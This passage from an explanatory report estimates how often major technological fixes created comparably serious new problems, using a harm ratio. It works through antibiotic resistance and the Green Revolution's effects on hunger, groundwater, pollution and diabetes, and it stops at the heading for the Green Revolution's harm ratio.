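# How often have major technical fixes created new problems as serious as the ones they solved?

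## What counts as a fix that created a comparably serious problem?

A technological fix is a technology that people adopt widely to reduce a specific large harm. Examples include antibiotics for bacterial infection, high-yield crops for hunger, substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nuclear arsenals, which governments built partly to deter other great powers from going to war. There is a good case that all four reduced the harm they targeted, but a new problem followed each one, such as resistant bacteria in the case of antibiotics.

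Two people can look at the same history and get very different answers for how often a fix created a problem as serious as the one it solved, depending on what they count. Almost every technology has some bad consequence, so counting every fix that had one gives a figure close to 100 per cent. The figure is lower, perhaps far lower, if only fixes that did more harm than good are counted.

Either figure would be a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. A person about to open a restaurant might start from the share of new restaurants in the same city that closed within three years, and only then consider what is special about their own. It matters a great deal which class they choose, such as all restaurants or only expensive ones, and how cases get into it. If people remember restaurants mainly because they failed, a list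 made from memory will contain too many failures. This is selection bias, the error that arises when cases enter the sample because of the outcome being counted.

Much of the current interest in how often fixes create comparably serious problems comes from artificial intelligence. Some people hope that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will cure diseases and end poverty, which would be a technological fix on a very large scale. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers or users intend. Solving it once and for all, as some people hope to do, would also be a fix. Whether the history of medicine and farming has any bearing on AI is a separate question, best left until there is an estimate of the rate.

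### The claim that solutions breed problems

The sociologist Robert Merton made unanticipated consequences an academic subject in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He traced them to several causes, including ignorance, error, and wanting the immediate result so badly that one never considers the later ones. He did not hold that such consequences are usually bad. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that people sometimes expect the bad effects of what they do: a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness tells the patient not to drive, because the doctor expects the effect without intending it. This difference doesn't matter when counting harm, since a crash does the same damage whether or not the doctor expected it.

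The French historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul went much further than Merton. In March 1962 he sent a long essay to a conference on technology in Santa Barbara, California, which he did not attend, claiming that technical progress raises more problems than it solves. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014), one attendee, *Scientific American* editor Gerard Piel, thought Ellul's central notion was too broad. Another, the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt, blamed the essay's gloom on an upbringing on "printed paper".

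Piel had a point, because by "technique" Ellul meant the "totality of methods rationally arrived at" in every field of human activity, and nobody can compare a world that has such methods with a world that has none. An earlier claim of Ellul's is easier to test. He wrote in 1954 that every technical application has unforeseeable secondary effects "more disastrous than the lack of the technique would have been" (quoted in Countercurrents' *Jacques Ellul a prophet for our tech saturated times*, 2018). Because this claim covers each technique individually, one harmless technique is enough to refute it, and eyeglasses probably do. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) gives them as an example of a fix that is potent and innocuous. The interesting claim is therefore the weaker one that techniques often have such effects.

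The best-known defence of fixes came from Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, who coined the phrase "technological fix", as Johnston recounts in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018). Weinberg made his case in an April 1966 lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, and again that December in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*. Solving a social problem directly means persuading the many people whose behaviour causes it to act differently, while solving a technological problem involves far fewer decisions. Weinberg therefore thought that using technology was usually quicker where it could replace persuasion. A safer car reduces traffic deaths without people having to become better drivers first, and a woman decides only once to use an intrauterine device but has to decide every day to take the pill.

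Weinberg granted that technical fixes tend "to replace one social problem with another" and that critics were right to call them temporary expedients, but argued that they make intractable problems less intractable and "buy time" for slower social change. This position is compatible with almost any view about how often fixes go badly wrong, because it leaves open the size of the replacement problem, and replacing a large problem with a small one is an improvement.

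Hight and Norbisrath quote Lisa Rosner, who wrote in 2004 that "technological fix" had become a dismissive term for something quick and cheap that "creates more problems than it solves". By that definition, every technological fix has backfired, so measuring how often fixes backfire requires a definition that leaves the outcome open.

Edward Tenner's book *Why Things Bite Back* (1996) introduced the term "revenge effect". Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge* summarises this as an effect that reverses a technology's benefit for at least some of its users, unlike an ordinary side effect or trade-off. In Tenner's example, safety rules that merely raise air fares involve a trade-off. If a rule requires parents to buy a separate seat for a baby and many families drive instead, however, more children could die than if the babies had flown on their parents' laps, because driving is more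 dangerous. That fix would do more harm than it prevents, but Tenner's definition also covers much milder cases, because the reversal need only affect a small group. The easy typing action of laptops led to more wrist injuries than typewriters had, which counts as a revenge effect even if laptops benefited everyone else.

The economist Albert Hirschman was suspicious of arguments that fixes backfire. His 1988 lecture on "the perverse effect", *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, was the forerunner of his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, which sorted the standard objections to social reform into three kinds. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) restates them as claims that a proposal would aggravate the problem it is meant to solve (perversity), fail to reduce it (futility), or endanger some other goal or value (jeopardy). Hirschman called perversity "the single most popular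 and effective weapon" of reactionary rhetoric, as quoted by the blog Waggish. These arguments can be mechanical. In the American debate over gun control, opponents of restrictions say that the restrictions would increase violence and also, as The New York Review of Books observes, that they would have essentially no effect.

Hirschman was writing about welfare and voting more than about machines, but his argument also applies to technical fixes. People predict that good and bad proposals alike will backfire, so the popularity of that prediction isn't evidence either way about how often they do. A stock argument can still be correct in a given case, and Hirschman found stock arguments on the progressive side as well, according to the entry on *The Rhetoric of Reaction* in Kris Yotam's wiki. Determining how often fixes backfire requires measuring both their benefits and the damage they cause.

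### The harm ratio

The simplest such measurement is a fraction:

harm ratio = harm done by the new problem ÷ harm the fix removed

The harm a fix causes and the harm it prevents are both differences from a world without the fix. If a fix prevents 1,000,000 deaths and causes 150,000 deaths of another kind, its harm ratio is 150,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.15.

Whether a harm ratio of 0.15 is "comparably serious" is a matter of judgement, so this report uses two explicit thresholds. A fix meets the strict threshold if its harm ratio is 1 or more, meaning the new problem is at least as large as the harm removed. It meets the lenient threshold if the ratio is 0.1 or more, meaning the new problem is at least a tenth as large. The invented fix meets only the lenient threshold. Meeting a threshold counts against a fix, but one with a ratio of 0.15 is still well worth having, since it saves 850,000 lives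 on balance.

The older claims imply different harm ratios. Ellul's 1954 sentence puts the ratio above 1 for every technique. Hirschman's perversity thesis also puts it above 1, but requires the new harm to be of the same kind as the old. Weinberg's concession and Tenner's revenge effect fit any ratio above zero. Farnam Street notes that smoke alarms, for example, cause a small number of cancers each year but save many more lives. They have a kind of revenge effect, but their harm ratio is close to zero.

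Asking only whether the new problem is serious, without dividing the harm a fix causes by the harm it prevents, inflates the count. Successful fixes address such enormous harms that even a small fraction of one is a large number of people. In a hypothetical set of ten fixes that each prevent 10,000,000 deaths, three cause no deaths, five cause 200,000 each, and two cause 2,000,000 each. Since 200,000 deaths is serious by any ordinary standard, seven of the ten would count as having created a serious new problem. Only the two with a ratio of 0.2 pass the lenient threshold, and none passes the strict one. The inflation also grows as fixes get better, because a fix that prevents more deaths can cause more deaths at the same ratio.

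The ratio is also misleading when a fix barely worked, because the harm removed is close to zero and almost any new damage makes the ratio huge. Such a case is a failed fix that did a little damage, so the absolute numbers should always appear next to the ratio.

### Choices that move the ratio

The arithmetic is less objective than it looks. It depends on at least four choices by the person doing it, and each choice can change which side of a threshold a fix falls on.

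The result also depends on the time window. Suppose the invented fix prevents 50,000 deaths a year from the start, and the new problem appears after ten years and then kills 15,000 people a year. In a study that stops at year ten, the ratio of deaths caused to deaths prevented is zero. It is 0.15 at year 20 and 0.225 at year 40, and it approaches 0.3 but never reaches it. If people abandon the fix at year 20 but the damage continues, as it might with a long-lived pollutant, the benefit stays at 1,000,000 deaths prevented while the deaths caused accumulate. The fix then crosses the strict threshold about 57 years after its last use. Recent fixes therefore tend to look better than they may turn out to be.

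Choosing what to compare the fix against is even harder. "Without the fix" could mean that people did nothing else, or that they used the next best method. If another method would have prevented 800,000 of the 1,000,000 deaths without causing harm, the fix prevented only 200,000 additional deaths, and the 150,000 deaths it caused now give a ratio of 0.75. A case from Hight and Norbisrath shows how difficult the comparison is in practice. Arsenic in the smoke from a copper smelter in Montana began killing cattle in 1902. In 1923 the Anaconda Copper Mining Company installed electrostatic precipitators, which cut the arsenic emissions to about a third. The company sold some of the captured arsenic to insecticide makers in the American South, and over 250,000 cubic yards of concentrated arsenic dust remained on the site when the plant closed in 1981. Hight and Norbisrath see some reason to think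 that the fix made the overall damage worse.

The precipitators may have created a comparably serious problem. But the arsenic that still went up the chimney after 1923, by some estimates 25 tons a day, should not count against them, because they failed to remove that harm but did not cause it. The arsenic on southern cotton and other fields does count, minus the amount that insecticide makers would have bought from another supplier, which no one can look up.

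The result also depends on the unit. Deaths are convenient, but a death at age five and a death at age 80 are different losses. If the 1,000,000 people whose lives the fix saved were children who would each live another 60 years, and the 150,000 people it killed were old and had ten years left, the ratio in years of life is 1.5 million ÷ 60 million, or 0.025, and the fix no longer meets even the lenient threshold. Health economists use measures that also count years of illness. There is no agreed way to convert lost privacy, damaged rivers or extinct species into human lives, and reporting those harms separately is more honest than inventing a conversion rate.

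The fourth choice arises when the new problem is a danger that has not materialised. The only usable quantity is then expected harm, the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability. Suppose a fix prevents 1,000,000 deaths but creates some chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. If that chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 1,000,000 deaths and the ratio is 1. At one in 10,000 the ratio is 0.1, and at one in 100,000 it is 0.01. Experts can easily disagree about the probability of a rare event by a factor of 100, so the same facts support all three verdicts. Waiting does not help much, because the observed ratio stays at zero unless the disaster happens, at which point it jumps to 1,000.

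### Four routes to a new problem

Fixes go wrong in different ways, and the way affects how anyone should do the sum.

**Loss of effect** means that the fix works less well over time. If a gardener sprays the same insecticide every summer, the few insects that can tolerate it survive and breed, and after some years the spray does little. Most of the damage that follows is the original problem returning, since the insects were eating the roses before the spray existed. There is new harm only if things end up worse than they would have been without the spray, for instance because it also killed the insects' natural predators. Counting every failure of the fix as new harm gives an upper limit on the ratio.

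A **side effect** occurs when a fix keeps working but causes harm of another kind or in another place. For example, air conditioning cools an underground train but releases the heat onto the platform, where other passengers are waiting. Side effects are usually the easiest to measure, if someone thinks to look for them.

**Dependence** means that people come to rely on a fix so heavily that losing it would be a disaster. Lifts make it practical to live on the thirtieth floor, but an elderly resident there is in real trouble during a long power cut. This vulnerability causes no harm while the lift runs, so its seriousness depends on how likely an interruption is and how quickly people could find a substitute.

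The last route is **rarer but larger disasters**, where the fix makes harmful events less frequent but the worst ones more severe. For example, someone who keeps mislaying single keys might put them all on one ring with a large tag. They will lose keys much less often, but if the ring falls down a drain, they will be locked out of their house, car and office at once. A fix like this will look like a success in a short record, because many years pass before the first disaster.

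## Did antibiotic resistance cancel the gains from antibiotics?

Antibiotics, which kill bacteria or stop them growing, are the best-known case of a fix losing its effect. Resistant infections now kill over a million people a year who would have survived with a working drug. But antibiotics almost certainly still save more people than resistance kills, and many of those who die of resistant infections would also have died if antibiotics had never existed.

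### How bacteria become resistant

Anyone who takes an antibiotic exposes billions of bacteria to it, including harmless ones in the gut, and a few may already have a gene that protects them. Our World in Data's *Antibiotics and Antibiotic Resistance* describes some bacteria that make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and similar drugs, and others that make proteins that pump tetracycline, another antibiotic, out of the cell. Making these proteins uses energy and can slow growth, so resistant bacteria tend to stay rare when no drug is present. Once the drug has killed most of their competitors, the survivors have the food and space to themselves, and their descendants take over. Resistance can evolve within one person in days to months and spread through a population in weeks to years.

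Resistance also spreads between species. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another on contact. A harmless gut bacterium that survived a course of antibiotics for a sore throat can pass its resistance genes to a dangerous species that arrives months later. Some plasmids carry several resistance genes, so treatment with one drug can favour bacteria that also resist others. Farms add to the problem because at least two-thirds of the world's antibiotics go to livestock.

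### How many deaths antibiotics prevent

Infections, most of them probably bacterial, caused about a third of deaths in the United States and United Kingdom in 1901 and about 5 per cent in 1990, according to *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development*. Antibiotics explain only part of this fall. Deaths from infection were already falling before doctors had effective drugs, and sanitation and living standards improved over the same decades. One review, *Antimicrobial Resistance*, repeats a claim that antibiotics lengthened the average human life by 23 years, which may give them credit for some of these other improvements.

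Sulfa drugs, the first medicines that worked against a range of deadly bacterial infections, offer a cleaner test. Nobody could patent the active ingredient, so production in the United States grew quickly from 1937, several years before penicillin reached civilians. The drugs worked against pneumonia, scarlet fever and the infections that killed many women after childbirth, but not against tuberculosis. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) therefore uses death rates from 1925 to 1943 to check whether deaths from the treatable diseases fell faster than deaths from tuberculosis after 1937. Most other things that made Americans healthier in those years, such as better food, should have reduced tuberculosis deaths as well.

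"Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality" found that sulfa drugs cut maternal mortality in the United States by 24 to 36 per cent, pneumonia mortality by 17 to 32 per cent and scarlet fever mortality by 52 to 65 per cent between 1937 and 1943. The ranges come from two versions of the calculation, one that allows a single drop in 1937 and one that also allows a steeper decline afterwards. The drugs reduced overall mortality by 2 to 3 per cent and raised life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years. American life expectancy rose by about 4.8 years over the same period, according to the paper's 2009 working version, so most of the improvement had other causes.

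The pneumonia estimate is the least certain of the three. Official statistics combined pneumonia with influenza, which sulfa drugs do not treat. The estimate in the working paper also roughly halved when the economists left out 1935 to 1937, years in which deaths rose for unexplained reasons, while the other two estimates hardly changed. Black Americans gained less than white Americans, although a full course of the drugs cost under $100 in 2009 dollars.

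Penicillin is harder to study because it arrived alongside other medical advances. The best evidence comes from Italy, where deaths from diseases that penicillin can treat fell by 58 per cent after 1947, according to *Reductions in Mortality Rates and Health Disparities with the Introduction of Penicillin*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Deaths from influenza, cancer and heart disease showed no such change. The fall amounts to 30 deaths prevented each year per 100,000 people.

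Worldwide totals are much less certain. Human Progress cites an estimate that penicillin has saved about 82 million lives, while Science Heroes' *The People Behind the Discoveries* puts the number at 203 million. Neither covers other antibiotics. The Italian figure is a better starting point, but it is probably too low for all antibiotics together. *The future of antibiotics* reports that treatment lowers the risk of death by about 25 percentage points in pneumonia caught outside hospital and by 75 points in endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. Antibiotics can still produce large gains where children rarely get them. Our World in Data reports that in trials in several African countries, one or two doses a year of the antibiotic azithromycin cut child mortality by around 15 per cent.

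### How many deaths resistance causes

The main global estimates come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, who drew on 520 million records and bacterial samples. They estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. The larger figure includes the smaller, but a summary attached to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) treats the two as separate, describing resistance as causing more than a million deaths and being "linked to 4.7 million others".

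Suppose 100 patients have a resistant bloodstream infection and 30 of them die, but only 20 would have died if the usual drug had worked. Ten deaths are attributable to resistance, because that measure compares the resistant infection with a treatable one. All 30 are associated with resistance, because that measure uses no infection as the comparison.

Without antibiotics, at least 30 of the 100 patients would probably die, but neither comparison uses that baseline. The ten attributable deaths are therefore deaths that antibiotics would have prevented if the infections had not been resistant, rather than extra deaths caused by using antibiotics.

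Antibiotics do add harm if they cause infections that would not otherwise have happened, which depends on whether resistant bacteria infect additional people or replace treatable bacteria. *Burden of Antimicrobial Resistance* (de Kraker and Lipsitch, 2021) reviewed the evidence for each species. European data on five major bacteria suggested mainly additional infections. In two Boston hospitals, infections with MRSA, a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related drugs, declined while treatable infections with the same species held steady. If MRSA had been replacing treatable strains, treatable infections should have increased as it declined. For *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, the evidence suggested replacement instead.

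The trend also differs by age, and by whether one counts deaths or healthy years lost. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that deaths attributable to resistance fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021 among children under five, as vaccination spread and water and sanitation improved. Among people aged 70 and over, they rose by almost 90 per cent. Attributable deaths are forecast to reach 1.91 million in 2050, about 70 per cent more than in 2022, mostly because populations will be larger and older. The total from 2025 to 2050 would be 39.1 million. Because the victims will be older, the healthy years lost to death and illness would rise by only about 9 per cent. All these numbers rely heavily on modelling, and the data on how often infection contributes to deaths from other causes came from only 23 countries.

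### The harm ratio for antibiotics

Dividing the 2021 death rates by the benefit in Italy, 30 fewer deaths per 100,000, gives very different ratios depending on which deaths count as harm.

| Deaths counted as harm | Deaths per 100,000 people | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths associated with resistance | 59.7 | 2.0 |
| All deaths attributable to resistance | 14.5 | 0.48 |
| Only deaths from additional infections, if these are 10 per cent of associated deaths | 6.0 | 0.20 |
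| Only deaths from additional infections, if there are none | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of 2.0 would be right only if every resistant infection existed because of antibiotics. That is not credible, since pneumonia and tuberculosis killed huge numbers of people before the drugs were available. The ratio of 0.48 counts lost benefit as harm. Such a ratio cannot exceed 1, because a drug that has stopped working completely has no more benefit to lose. Resistance could cancel the gains from antibiotics, but it could not turn them into a net harm without additional infections.

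Counting only additional infections fits the definition of the harm ratio best, but the 10 per cent is a guess. The table also leaves out direct side effects, such as allergic reactions and about 100 deaths in 1937 from an untested liquid sulfa preparation.

The number of deaths prevented, the denominator in these ratios, is also uncertain. If antibiotics as a whole prevent three times as many deaths as penicillin did in Italy, the ratios fall from 0.48 to 0.16 and from 0.20 to 0.07. Fox News reports 36 million deaths from resistance since 1990. Dividing that figure by the two popular totals of lives saved by penicillin gives 0.18 and 0.44, but this is a cruder check because the periods and drugs do not match.

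Antibiotics do not meet the strict threshold on any plausible count. Even at the low Italian figure for their benefit, they would meet it only if about half of all deaths associated with resistance came from infections that would not have happened without antibiotics. They meet the lenient threshold if lost benefit counts as harm. If only new harm counts, they are a borderline case. These additional infections would then need to account for 5 per cent of deaths associated with resistance at the Italian figure, or 15 per cent at three times that benefit. The European evidence makes such shares believable, but nobody has measured them against a world without antibiotics.

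### Dependence on working drugs

The ratio also leaves out what would happen if the drugs failed altogether. Surgeons give antibiotics before many operations to kill bacteria that get into the wound. Chemotherapy and anti-rejection drugs for organ transplants weaken the immune system, so patients rely on antibiotics when they catch an infection. In 1941, just before penicillin, about 80 per cent of patients with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the bloodstream died, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*.

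Without antibiotics, surgeons would still operate, as they did before the drugs existed, but they would have to be choosier. A burst appendix would justify a high risk of infection, but a worn hip might not. De Kraker and Lipsitch cite evidence that preventive antibiotics already fail more often in bowel surgery as resistance becomes more common.

Much of this loss would again be a loss of benefits that antibiotics had provided, because without them most of these treatments would be far more dangerous or would not exist. Antibiotics are also unlikely to fail suddenly and completely, since resistance usually spreads one drug and one bacterial species at a time, and doctors can often switch to another drug, though sometimes a more toxic one. But hospitals now bring together many patients with weak immune systems, and a resistant strain that reached them could do damage that had no equivalent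 in 1930.

### From Fleming's warning to the present

As early as 1940, researchers documented a penicillin-resistant strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, according to *Vaccine Evolution and Its Application to Fight Modern Threats*. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin in 1928, warned the public about resistance in 1945, the year the drug became widely available in the United States. In his Nobel lecture that December, he imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat and passes the now-resistant bacteria to his wife. She develops pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies.

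*Can Antibiotic Stewardship Be Achieved by Utilizing the Stewardship Through Educating Patients* recounts that resistance to penicillin was a clinical concern by the 1950s. By the late 1960s, over 80 per cent of *Staphylococcus aureus* strains were resistant to it. For a while, new drugs made up for the old ones' lost effectiveness. Companies introduced almost two-thirds of all antibiotic classes between the 1940s and the 1960s, but discovery had slowed by the 1970s.

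A coordinated global response took much longer. In 2014 the British government set up a review whose forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050 became famous, though other researchers criticised it. The World Health Organization (WHO) committed to a global action plan in 2015, 70 years after Fleming's warning, and the United Nations General Assembly held a high-level meeting on resistance in 2016.

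In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). By November 2026, 173 countries had national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 per cent of countries reported that their plans were both funded and fully implemented. Only 36 per cent had a national laboratory equipped to test for the main resistant bacteria and fungi.

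New drugs are still scarce. American regulators approved gepotidacin, a new type of antibiotic for urinary tract infections, in March 2025. But Naghavi and colleagues note that most candidates in late development are variants of existing classes, and that resistance often appears before a new drug goes on sale. Companies also have little financial incentive to develop antibiotics, because patients take them for short periods and doctors hold the newest ones in reserve. Britain is therefore testing annual payments for access to a drug, regardless of how much hospitals use. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that a steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*, would prevent 11.1 million deaths from 2025 to 2050. They estimate that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92.0 million, although that figure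 includes deaths unrelated to resistance.

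## Did the Green Revolution replace hunger with problems of similar size?

From the mid-1960s, the Green Revolution spread high-yielding crop varieties, and the fertiliser and irrigation they needed, through Asia, Latin America and later Africa. It probably prevented tens of millions of infant deaths. It also drained groundwater in India, polluted rivers and coasts, exposed farm workers to pesticides and may have caused some cases of diabetes. These harms are serious, but together they are very likely smaller than the benefit.

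### Short plants and guaranteed prices

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall, and with a lot of fertiliser their grain gets heavy and the stalks fall over. Breeders in Mexico and the Philippines solved this by producing plants that had short, stiff stalks and put more of their energy into grain. The Mexican wheat got its shortness from Norin 10, a Japanese variety that the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug and his colleagues began using in 1954. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) said that a kilogram of nitrogen fertiliser added 10 kilograms of grain with the old varieties and 20 to 25 with the new ones.

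The seeds spread with government help. Borlaug urged governments to guarantee farmers a fair price, make fertiliser available and lend them the money to buy it. India imported 18,000 tons of Mexican seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from a record 12.3 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. In Punjab, a north-western state at the centre of the programme, officials encouraged farmers to replace pulses, maize and oilseeds with wheat and rice, according to Undark's *The Downstream Effects of India's Green Revolution*. The area planted with rice there grew nearly 14-fold between 1960 and 2023.

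### Incomes and infant deaths

Other things besides seeds improved after 1965, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the seeds' effect. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) avoided this by using the dates when international research centres released the first high-yielding variety of each crop, such as 1965 for wheat and 1984 for cassava. Within each of 90 developing countries, they compared yields (the harvest per hectare) of crops that already had new varieties with those of crops that did not, since a drought or a new road should affect both groups. They then used each country's mix of crops before the Green Revolution to predict how much it would gain, and checked whether countries with larger predicted gains did better.

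Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. They estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, GDP per head in the developing world would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010. The population would have been 223 million larger, because more food reduced births by more than it reduced deaths. Without any Green Revolution, GDP per head might have been half as high, though they consider that scenario implausible because other breeders would probably have made similar advances eventually.

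Their figures leave out environmental damage. While writing early drafts, Gollin also sat on an assessment panel for the network of research centres that bred many of the crops. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) cites another study that used a similar method but found no increase in national income.

Von der Goltz and colleagues studied infant deaths using records of about 600,000 rural children in 37 countries. They used the crops that people grew in each place to estimate how quickly new varieties arrived there. Northern Nigeria, for instance, grew a lot of millet and did not get improved varieties until the 1980s. Infant mortality fell faster than the national trend in places that got the new crops sooner. They estimate that the crops reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, during a period when the rate fell from 18 to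 8 per cent. This estimate subtracts any harm that farm chemicals did to babies in the same places.

Green Revolution crops were preventing 3 to 6 million infant deaths a year by 2000 and had prevented over 100 million in total, according to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*. These totals are extrapolated from a study that covered only rural mothers who had never moved. If the crops cut infant mortality by 2.4 percentage points, preventing 3 million deaths a year would require 125 million births, roughly every birth in the developing world.

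Studies of single countries also found fewer infant deaths. *The Green revolution and infant mortality in India* (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2020) compared districts, and von der Goltz and colleagues describe the results as similar to their own. The effect looks smaller in rural China, where *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a difference of only 0.14 percentage points between counties with typical land and counties with land one standard deviation (a typical difference between places) better suited to the crops. Comparing counties misses benefits that reached all of them, such as cheaper grain, so the total effect in China could be much larger.

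### The disputes over famine and land

Borlaug said in 1970 that widespread famine in southern Asia had "appeared inevitable" five years earlier. Glenn Davis Stone, a professor of environmental science, disputes this in The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (2023). He argues that India was importing wheat because its government had put heavy industry first, accepted cheap American surplus grain and encouraged farmers to grow export crops. Farmers had switched millions of acres from rice to jute. After the drought of 1965–67, India's total food grain production grew no faster than before. Growth in wheat production rose, while growth in rice, maize and pulses slowed. Stone thinks wheat production grew faster mainly because the government paid more for wheat.

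Stone may be right about the famine, but an unchanged growth rate does not show that the seeds achieved nothing. Farmers may need new methods just to keep production growing at the old rate, and Borlaug pointed out that densely populated Asian countries had little new land to farm. Stone's argument is a problem for the comparison between crops, since moving fertiliser and good land from pulses to wheat would widen the gap in yields without producing more food. But Gollin and colleagues also found that total yields rose more in the countries with the largest predicted gains, which is hard to explain by shifts between crops alone. The evidence on infants does not depend on an imminent famine either, because malnutrition also kills babies in ordinary years.

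Borlaug believed that higher yields would protect forests because farmers could grow the same food on less land. But higher yields could also make each hectare more profitable, giving farmers a reason to clear more. In Gollin and colleagues' theory, the result depends on trade. A country that can export its extra grain will farm more land, while one that eats what it grows may need less. Their data support Borlaug. Countries that benefited more from the new varieties used less land for food crops than they otherwise would have, and the effect on all cropland was in the same direction but smaller. The calculation leaves out changes in world prices, so it may miss forests that farmers cleared or spared in other countries.

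### Groundwater in north-west India

Punjab's farmers water much of their rice with groundwater from drilled pipes called tube wells. The state had 200,000 tube wells in 1970 and now has more than 1.5 million, according to Undark. Electricity is cheap, so farmers pay little to pump more water, and the government buys rice at an assured price. One farmer told Undark that growing rice in his village was "sheer wastage of water", but he grows it anyway because of the assured price.

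Punjab pumped 26.3 cubic kilometres of groundwater in 2025–26, 52 per cent more than the sustainable limit of 17.3, according to Down To Earth's *Punjab's groundwater crisis*. NDTV's *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling* reports that the water table has fallen by about 14 metres since 1998. Farmers therefore need deeper wells and stronger pumps, which many with small farms cannot afford. Deeper water also tends to contain more salt, fluoride and uranium. Many people in southern Punjab blame polluted water for local cancers, but the link is unproven.

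The shortage is regional. India as a whole pumps about 61 per cent of the groundwater it could take sustainably, according to the Central Ground Water Board's *Dynamic Groundwater Resources Assessment, 2025*. Some of the damage may be reversible, since *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* found places where groundwater stopped falling or rose again after measures such as regulation. India could also keep the new wheat while charging more for electricity or buying less rice. The subsidies are therefore as much to blame as the seeds, but they were part of the programme that spread the seeds, so it makes sense to count the harm against the Green Revolution.

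### Fertiliser and pesticides

Factories make synthetic nitrogen fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, usually with natural gas. Indian farmers used 58,000 tons of nitrogen in 1950–51 and 1.2 million tons in 1969–70, according to Borlaug. Stone calculates that they used 8 kilograms of fertiliser per ton of food in 1965 and 44 in 1980.

Stone writes in The India Forum that only 17 per cent of the fertiliser farmers apply worldwide ends up in food that people eat. Most of the rest washes into rivers, lakes and seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, bacteria use up the oxygen in the water and fish suffocate. Producing and using fertiliser also releases greenhouse gases, and nitrate in well water can make babies dangerously ill. The Green Revolution caused only part of this pollution, because European and American farmers would have used synthetic fertiliser anyway.

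Pesticides can poison the people who spray them and contaminate food and water. Von der Goltz and colleagues cite evidence that farm chemicals increase infant deaths, including a study of herbicides on Brazilian soy. Their estimate of lives saved accounts for such deaths among infants but not among older children and adults. Many of the uncounted deaths are suicides, because a toxic pesticide in the house makes an impulsive attempt more likely to be fatal. It is hard to say how many of these deaths result from the new crops, because farmers also spray cotton and vegetables, and many new wheat varieties resisted disease better than the old ones, which reduced the need for some chemicals.

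### Diabetes

Diabetes became four times as common in India between 1971 and 2014, according to the economist Sheetal Sekhri in the American Economic Association's *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024). In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) tested whether the Green Revolution's high-yielding seeds contributed. The seeds need water at the right time, so farmers adopted them faster in districts with plenty of groundwater. Sekhri and Shastry compared men born before 1966, when the seeds first reached Indian farmers, with men born later, and checked whether the increase in diabetes from the older group to the younger was larger in those districts than elsewhere.

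In most versions of Sekhri and Shastry's calculation, the Green Revolution raised the diabetes rate among men in groundwater-rich districts by about 1 to 4 percentage points. An increase of 2 points would mean two million extra cases for every 100 million men exposed. They found no effect on cancer, asthma or tuberculosis, which suggests that these districts were not simply sicker or better at diagnosing everything. The increase was concentrated in rice-growing areas. Sekhri thinks that mothers and young children ate more white rice and less millet and barley, which raised the children's risk of diabetes later in life.

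The finding is not very secure. Sekhri and Shastry found no effect in women, which Sekhri suggests may be because women tend to develop diabetes later. When interviewers returned to most of the same people in 2011–12, the estimate for men was 1.4 points and could not be distinguished from zero, even though the men were older and any effect should have been easier to see. Both rounds relied on people reporting a doctor's diagnosis. A separate survey measured blood sugar, but Sekhri and Shastry classed a fasting level of 90 milligrams per decilitre as diabetes, a level that American guidelines treat as normal.

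*From Blessing to Burden*, a working paper that used climate instead of groundwater to identify the most affected districts, provides some independent support. It found that people exposed in early childhood were shorter and had more metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions that includes high blood sugar. But higher income, rather than diet, may explain the metabolic disease. The economist Kaivan Munshi found that such diseases become more common once income passes roughly the median, even among people of normal weight, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale professor explains high rates of metabolic disease in developing world*. If the new crops made families richer, the Green Revolution would still be partly responsible.

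### The harm ratio for the Green Revolution

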